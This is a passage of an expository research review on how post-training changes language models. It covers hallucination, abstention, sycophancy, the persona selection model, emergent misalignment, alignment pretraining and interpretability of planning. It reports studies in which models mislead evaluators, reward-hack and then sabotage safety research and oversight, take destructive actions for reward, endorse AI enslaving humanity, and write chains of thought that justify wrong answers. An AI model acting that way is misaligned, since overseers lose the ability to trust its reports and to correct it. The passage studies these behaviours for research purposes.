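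| Rarely answered correctly | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, because the model has learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing those facts from the training set also works.

Schulman's argument is one possible reason for the damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and found a similar drop of about 15 points on known facts. To compare explanations, they taught a model invented facts about two kinds of names: realistic ones, such as "Bergadena", a made-up city in Greece, and random codes. If the model were only learning to answer without knowing, both kinds should do equal harm. Realistic names did more damage as their number grew, but a million facts about codes did almost none. After learning about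 Bergadena, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations.

Their remedy is consistent with this. They added a penalty for moving away from the output of an earlier copy of the model, much like the divergence penalty in RLHF. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only 2 points. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones.

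This doesn't refute Schulman's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered that question correctly before fine-tuning. Their test therefore excludes a birthday that the base model never learned, which is the case his argument fits best. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a finding by Kang and colleagues that is relevant to that case. When fine-tuned models received unfamiliar questions, they imitated the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in training. A model trained on confident dates for such examples would then invent a date, while one trained on "I don't know" might abstain.

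### Declining to answer

Reinforcement learning can make a model decline more or less often, depending on the reward. OpenAI trained GPT-4 using a classifier that rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version gave suggestions, but refused to explain how to build a bomb. These refusals were due to policy rather than missing knowledge, but the same method could reward a model for saying "I don't know". If abstaining earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, training should instead encourage guessing.

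Naboulsi's checkpoints allow a small test of this, because the last stage of training for both Tülu models was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that stage, the share of answers with citations rose only from 79.8 to 80.3 per cent for the smaller model and from 84.1 to 84.2 per cent for the larger. But the models were already giving references most of the time, so there was little abstention left for this stage to reduce.

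Instructions still had a large effect. When models were told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 31.9 per cent of all answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7 per cent when they were given only the question. Naboulsi also cites Ren and colleagues, who found that frontier models of 2026 never abstained on hard science problems unless the prompt allowed it, in which case they abstained 27.3 per cent of the time. Post-trained models can therefore abstain, but they answer by default.

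### Sycophancy

Preference training should produce sycophancy more directly than any other error, but most of the evidence does not compare trained models with their base models. Sharma and colleagues reported that five assistants were sycophantic and that human preferences can favor sycophancy. Both findings are consistent with RLHF causing it. But a base model might already agree with users because it was trained on a great deal of polite conversation, and a theorem by Shapira and colleagues implies that RLHF could even reduce that agreement.

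A before-and-after test would also have to include users who are wrong. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that a chatbot that changes its answer after an objection may be accommodating the user rather than correcting a mistake. If the user is right, the two look the same. Suppose a chatbot gives way to 90 per cent of sound objections and 80 per cent of mistaken ones. The first figure alone would make it look good at accepting corrections, even though whether an objection is sound has little effect on its reply.

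Some studies have compared models before and after training and found related effects. According to Naboulsi, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to. Qi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on 80 tasks they had chosen because a model could cheat on them. They flagged reasoning they call "grader sycophancy" in 27 per cent of episodes, though the model scored about as well as before on standard audits. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the 27 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary chatbots. These results show that optimising a judge's approval can teach a model to influence the judge. Both studies measured something broader than agreement with a user's opinion.

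### Less varied answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) attributes one RLHF model's poor calibration to reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the model's calibration on several tests.

Suppose, for example, that a base model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, each matching how often that answer is right. If training multiplies all the scores before the softmax by 2.5, the probabilities become 95.1, 4.2 and 0.7 per cent. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities, so the information about uncertainty was still there and an operator could recover it without retraining. But a temperature can't change the order of the answers, so if training had made a wrong answer the most probable, it would remain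 so.

The sharper distribution also weakens a common check for hallucination, asking twice and seeing whether the answers agree. In the example, two answers from the base model agree 54 per cent of the time and two from the sharpened model agree 91 per cent of the time, but the most likely answer is still right in only 70 per cent of cases.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. A user who repeats a question exactly could therefore get the same answer from the chat model each time, but a different one after rewording the question slightly. Averaging over paraphrases hardly improved the base model's calibration, so the model was already well calibrated for individual wordings.

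### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use those of the base model more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose that a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90 per cent and the second never.

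| Attempts | Base model, per cent | After reinforcement learning, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 10 | 58 | 50 |
| 100 | 93 | 50 |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model is ahead from seven attempts on. This pattern is expected if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, because the base model would then catch up with or overtake the trained model as the number of attempts, $k$, grows. If training added abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model fails however often it tries.

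Some of the measurements already described support the view that post-training makes models more reliable rather than giving them new abilities. On school mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models wrote out their steps, the most frequent of 50 answers was almost always right, although it was often far from unanimous. Such a model could score well on a single attempt just by giving its most frequent answer more often. OpenAI likewise wrote that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come primarily from pretraining, and that RLHF lowered exam results unless the developers worked to prevent it. However, OpenAI was describing RLHF in 2023, and the dispute is mostly about training with rewards that a program can check.

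The objective itself doesn't require the base model to overtake. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula for the best policy turns a success rate of $p$ into

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the 2 per cent on the second problem would become 99.8 per cent, so the ideal policy beats the base model at every $k$. If a trained model can no longer solve the second problem, the cause is how training works in practice. When the model writes eight answers to that problem, all eight are wrong 85 per cent of the time and provide no learning signal. Updates from easier problems change the same parameters and may make the rare solution even less likely.

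The formula also blurs the line between the two views. A success rate of exactly zero stays at zero, but a rate of one in a million becomes about 2 per cent, and then 99.8 per cent if developers make the trained model the new reference and repeat the process. The base model could already solve the problem, but users would almost never have seen it do so, so whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition. In practice, training on such a problem would need around a million attempts to find the first success, unless practice on easier problems had already raised the rate.

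At large values of $k$, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts. Invalid reasoning can produce correct answers too. In Ren and colleagues' study, as Naboulsi reports it, the rate at which models reached correct answers by shortcuts such as trying out possibilities rose from 2.2 per cent on easy problems to 37.4 per cent on the hardest. The base model's gains at high $k$ come mostly from problems it rarely solves, so a fair comparison has to check the derivations as well as the final numbers.

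## Evidence that the chatbot plays a character learned in pretraining

If post-training mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has, a chatbot's personality may come from pretraining too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that it does. In their account, predicting text teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and the chatbot writes that character's side of the dialogue.

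Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, do not claim to have originated the idea. They credit several predecessors, including Andreas (2022), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), and two pseudonymous writers, janus ("Simulators," 2022) and nostalgebraist ("the void," 2025). Their contribution is to name the idea, turn it into a rule for predicting the results of training, and collect the evidence for it.

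### From text to characters

One example is a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict how such a story continues, a network needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting forum discussions, speeches and interviews also requires some representation of what people want and know.

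A dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" is another document with characters in it. Even a base model can serve as a crude chatbot if the prompt contains enough of such a dialogue. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. According to the persona selection model, post-training changes what the Assistant is like, but the model is still continuing a dialogue in which the Assistant is a character.

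To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. They compare this to updating on evidence, which for a possible character $c$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ one can write as

$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose that after pretraining the Assistant is a thousand times as likely to be an honest programmer as a saboteur. Asked for ordinary code, the honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1 per cent of answers and the saboteur in 80 per cent. One training example with a hole multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 80, which raises the saboteur's probability to about 7 per cent. A second example raises it to 86 per cent. But if the user in the example asks for code with a hole, perhaps for a class on security, both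 characters supply it equally often, so the example doesn't change the odds.

### Training on insecure code

This example imitates an experiment by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, after a preprint the year before. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. According to Nature Asia's summary, the model then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code, as did other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. By Nature Asia's figures, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions. One answer was that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these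 questions.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. The persona selection model predicts both results.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 17 to 35 per cent. Copies trained on good advice from the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

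Loss of safety training, a rival explanation suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, can't fully explain why narrow fine-tuning makes models misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Safety training may still give some protection, because in a similar test with reinforcement learning, models without it became substantially more misaligned than models with it.

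When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it still became broadly misaligned in many cases. A reward is a single number, so it carries less detail about how a bad adviser writes than a demonstration of bad advice does. To Wang and colleagues, this suggests that the training drew on a representation the model already had. In some of its chains of thought, the model named a character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

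The updating rule gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It can't be used to predict the 20 per cent, because nobody has measured how probable each character is before the training. Suppose the example also included a careless programmer who was a hundred times as likely as the saboteur and left just as many security holes. Training on insecure code would then produce a careless Assistant 99 per cent of the time, and the Assistant would rarely talk about enslaving humanity.

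Taken literally, the rule also gives too much weight to old evidence. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. If every example counted equally, 200 good ones could hardly outweigh thousands of bad ones. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates a distribution over contexts, somewhat too strong.

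### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned because of what the code implies about the Assistant, changing that implication should reduce the misalignment. In inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues described in 2025, developers add a request for insecure code to the training prompts and leave the answers as they are. A model trained this way doesn't become broadly misaligned.

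Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, reports a similar case. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This wider effect disappeared when Claude was explicitly asked to cheat during training. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect, in which reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment.

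Some system prompts can still bring out misalignment after inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. They behaved normally without a system prompt or with one that asked for helpfulness and honesty, but "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. This fits the persona account, since the prompt names the character. However, "You write secure code" also brought some of it back. That instruction gives a person no special reason to be malicious, so a simpler association between mentions of code and the trained behaviour seems more likely in this case.

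### Chatbots that describe themselves as human

Marks and colleagues also point to chatbots' false statements about themselves. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and once claimed to have miscopied a number because the line had wrapped on the screen. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

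These statements are hallucinations by Kalai and colleagues' definition, but of a different kind from the invented birthday. The developers know that Claude has no blazer, and the training data contain plenty of information showing this. The statements make sense as lines for a human character. But "our ancestors" can also be explained without a character, since people wrote nearly all the text about human evolution and used that phrase, and a network that copied their phrasing would use it too. The MacBook excuse is better evidence of a character because it fits a particular person in a particular situation.

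Chatbots can also answer like fictional machines. Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 continue from a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded it. The answer is evidence about where the model gets its material, but it doesn't show that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers' sentence already said there was one.

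### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's vectors as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers work out what a feature represents by finding the texts in which it is most active. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and added each one to the vectors in the middle of the original model.

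Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues found the same pattern in open models. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after the most harmful fine-tuning. Subtracting a feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 brought the rate close to 1 per cent. Only about a fifth of the features they selected could induce misalignment, but random features from the same pool almost never did. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination.

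Their last experiment gives the account less support. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. One could reply that answers in a dialogue are evidence about the Assistant, while a story about a villain is evidence about someone else. But Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the difference came from the question-and-answer format or from the phrasing of machine-written text.

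Other work suggests that post-training reuses most of what pretraining built. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's vectors that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model.

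This evidence has a built-in bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on pretraining text describes everything in terms of what occurs in that text, so it may overlook anything that appears only after post-training. Marks and colleagues also worry that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones. The experiments that add and subtract features are stronger evidence because they show that the pretrained representation affects behaviour, though they don't rule out additional causes.

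### Changing what pretraining says about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters from the corpus, changing how the corpus portrays AI should change the chatbot. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

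They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. They had written matching training documents for only some of the scenarios. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
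| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Choosing at random between the two options would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent is weak evidence that web text had taught it to expect bad behaviour from AI. The rise to 51 per cent is also weak evidence. The fall to 9 per cent is clear, and it extends to scenarios for which no documents existed.

Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models in the same way, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. After this training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option in 34 per cent of the matching scenarios, and the model trained on good examples chose it in 9 per cent. The model that had seen extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that the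 effects of both kinds of document persist in the finished assistant, but the effect of the bad examples persisted only in other versions of the experiment. Good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put the character into the pretraining data. They took about a tenth of the documents, half of them harmful, and added to each a short first-person comment written to express a fixed set of values. Models with 3 billion parameters followed these values more closely when the comments were included from the start of pretraining than when they were added only at the end. Including them from the start also improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, while adding them late made no difference there. The benefit shrank when the post-training data didn't match the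 character.

Tice and colleagues had found that adding the documents in the last 1 per cent of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, 15.2 per cent of the model's choices were misaligned with late training, against 13.2 per cent when the documents were included throughout. Perhaps late training is enough when the documents resemble the test, but not when the model has to extend the values to something new. Neither study included reinforcement learning for reasoning, which developers of leading models now use heavily.

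Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested larger models and less favourable post-training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, and trained base models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter instead of picking the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed it 90 per cent of the time. After they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time.

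This isn't so strange under the updating rule. An example that both motives explain doesn't favor either, so the documents determine which motive is favored until a few clear examples outweigh them. The model's behavior in conversation is harder to explain, because it kept endorsing the charter about as often as before. One can describe this as a hypocritical character or as different characters in different contexts, but a theory that allows both descriptions will be hard to refute.

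The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 per cent relative to a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. When Baines and colleagues let the model write a chain of thought, it often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. They also cite a March 2026 finding by OpenAI researchers that such effects tend to disappear during training for reasoning, although researchers at Anthropic found that some survive reinforcement learning. Most of the results from Baines and colleagues come from a single training run per condition, and companies may have better unpublished methods.

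### Goals that belong to no character

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level without any human games, so whatever goals they had came from the reward. A chatbot starts from a pretrained network, so adapting an existing character takes less training than building something new. But as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, and on tasks less like anything in human text, the reward can shape more behaviour that no character would explain.

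Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has goals of its own. At one extreme, it does, and it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, post-training could create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, if developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to change character whenever the user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters did.

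The same mechanism could make a chatbot say something false without simulating a character who lies. If developers train a model to deny having any information about the 2024 Olympics, the network could simulate a character who knows about them and pretends not to. It could also switch, for that subject only, to a character whose information ends in 2020. Checking the usual character or its replacement for dishonesty would miss this switch, because neither is lying.

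The simplest version of the persona account does not explain some observations. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the task, harmless for heads and harmful for tails, and ended the message just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, whereas its base model was typically close to even across 50 variants. The model was writing the user's words, so post-training had changed its predictions outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect other text the model writes, but they accept that a network with its own preferences would explain the result as well.

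According to Baines and colleagues, the model that Qi and colleagues trained to seek reward looked ordinary in chat-based tests but took destructive actions to get reward.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and their observations don't settle the question. They didn't have the impression that the account became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they haven't measured this. They expect that post-training on a much larger scale could make it less useful.

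### Which errors the account explains

The account best explains errors that would be reasonable coming from a different speaker. Marks and colleagues mention that after Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names, it said that the United States has 38 states. That was true in the late nineteenth century, so the mistake makes sense if the training moved the character to that period. A theory that attributes errors to rare facts would not predict it, because the current number of states is a very common fact. The account also fits false claims about having a body, and harmful advice given after training on an unrelated kind of bad answer. It may partly explain sycophancy, since artificially adding a feature that is active when people flatter others in pretraining text makes the Assistant flatter too.

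The idea that the chatbot plays a character doesn't explain miscounted letters, because no ordinary human character, helpful or malicious, would count two Ds in DEEPSEEK. Marks and colleagues discuss similar errors, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" and claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare the network to an author who has a fact wrong and so can't write an expert who gets it right. This is plausible, and it agrees with the evidence that tokenisation and a lack of written steps cause much of the problem. But if it is right, the network's limits explain these errors and the character adds nothing to the explanation.

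When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, began its reply by calling it incorrect, and then apologised and called it correct. Marks and colleagues guess that training had given the Assistant two conflicting traits: knowledge of arithmetic and a habit of treating easy yes-or-no questions as tricks. A simple bias towards starting with "No" would explain the answer equally well.

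The character account is less useful for predicting which birthdays a model will invent than how often each birthday appears in the training corpus. It may be more useful for explaining why the model offers a date at all, since a character who always has an answer will give one whether or not the model has learned it. Marks and colleagues warn that teaching a chatbot to deny having a system prompt when it has one could make the Assistant more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" about facts it has learned may teach it to feign ignorance.

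## Measurements inside the network of planning and guessing

A common criticism of GPT models is that a network trained to predict the next token can only string likely words together. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known version in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a stochastic parrot, "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. In their view, its text can't rest on an intention to communicate or a model of the world, because the training data contain only the form of language. They argued that readers find the text coherent because they are used to looking for a speaker's meaning. Bender went further in a lecture, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance",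 and comparing asking it a question to asking a Magic 8 ball.

Taken literally, this criticism can't be right, because a blind guess at an AIME problem is right once in a thousand times, and gpt-oss-120b solved over 90 per cent of the 2025 set. A more charitable reading is that true statements are a by-product of training on text, which is consistent with how the pretraining loss is defined. Whether a network trained on form alone can have access to meaning depends partly on how one defines "meaning", and measurements won't settle that. But the criticism also implies that the network produces text from word statistics alone, and researchers can test this by examining what the network computes.

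### What the loss leaves open

At each position, the loss depends on a single probability, but it doesn't restrict how the network computes that probability. Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant." Suppose one occupation in ten takes "an". A network that ignores which occupation is coming gives "an" a probability of 10 per cent, for a loss of 2.3 nats on that token. A network that has already computed "accountant" can give "an" 95 per cent, for a loss of 0.05 nats. Training to reduce the loss on the article therefore favours computing the noun first.

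Training can also reward preparation for tokens further ahead. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so training on an error at a late token also changes how the network computes earlier vectors. The vector at the end of a line of verse could come to hold information that doesn't help predict the next token but lowers the loss ten tokens later. Training doesn't always find such a solution, as the path-finding task showed, so researchers have to look for it in trained models.

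### Finding features and testing them

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The individual numbers in its feed-forward layers are hard to interpret because each tends to be active in many unrelated contexts. The researchers therefore trained a second network, similar to the sparse autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, to reproduce the output of those layers from 30 million features. For a given prompt, they traced which features had raised or lowered which others, working back from the output token to the input words.

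This describes the substitute network, so they checked the results by changing features in the original. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the tracing, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and added California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would not have produced the right capital after the swap. (They found a memorised shortcut as well, operating alongside the two steps.)

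The substitute network only approximates the original, and it takes the original's attention patterns as given without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. The cases show that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, but not how common it is.

### Planning a rhyme

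Asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

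The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. They promoted features that are active before comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote different lines that led to "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also added a feature for "green" from another poem at each position in turn, while suppressing the two original candidates. This changed the last word only when they added the feature at the line break.

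They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the injected word but doesn't rhyme. One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent something broader than the word.

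This is good evidence against the claim that the model considers only the next word. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the substitute network lacks the relevant features or the model doesn't always plan.

### Rhymes in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters using a simpler method called steering. They averaged a model's internal vectors over many lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's vectors at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy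 will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal in language models, even at 1 billion parameters.

Two other studies used stricter tests and found much less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal representation as a plan only if it both causes a later word and shapes the preceding words to fit that word. They found such a plan in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model on the accountant sentence. Suppressing its "accountant" features made the correct "an" less probable. When a model had wrongly favoured "a", strengthening such features made "an" more probable. The smallest Qwen-3 models always predicted "a".

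In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models met only half of the definition. Steering changed the rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old line had. The tracing suggests that these models write most of the second line with little planning, and that near its end, attention retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a network learns it only after it has used up simpler ways of lowering the loss. Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to plan, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the network failed to predict it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might increase that pressure.

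*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that finding information about a coming rhyme inside a network does not prove that the network uses it to plan. Ma and Rui trained probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's internal vectors. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions. They then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the line-break vector contained information about the rhyme in those models too. Those two models used the vector at the rhyming word itself throughout.

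This helps to explain the disagreement. Ma and Rui point out that in most models, steering works at the last word of the first line. Changing the vector there may be much like changing the word that the next line has to rhyme with, and a model with no plan would also respond to that. As separate evidence of planning, Maar and colleagues found that when they removed the first line and the final word, the models still completed the second line with a suitable rhyme more often than chance. A shared topic could account for part of this, since a line about birds may end in "sing" whether or not it has to rhyme with "wing".

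Planning also seems to be limited to text that requires it. In a sample of general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

### Working towards a wrong answer

Working backwards from a goal can also produce falsehoods. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate result so that its chain of thought would reach that answer. Maar and colleagues cite a related 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. So a chain of thought doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

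Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic was also false. To add 36 and 59, it used one set of features to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, 5, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process. The pretraining objective accounts for this error well, because people's descriptions of addition mention carrying, not Haiku's features.

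In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations that a model could report. They measured how a small change in an internal vector affects the model's tendency to write each token in its vocabulary, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This let them list the words that a vector makes the model more likely to say. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

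When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Fluent text alone is therefore poor evidence of such reasoning, which partly supports Bender's warning to readers. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve these representations either, so they may be of little use for detecting an invented birthday. Apart from some extensions, the method also covers only concepts that a single token can express.

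### Familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues also studied guessing. They invented a person called Michael Batkin and had Haiku continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual dialogue format. Haiku completed it with "Pickleball". When they asked in the dialogue format which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In the dialogue, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a human and the Assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activity. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

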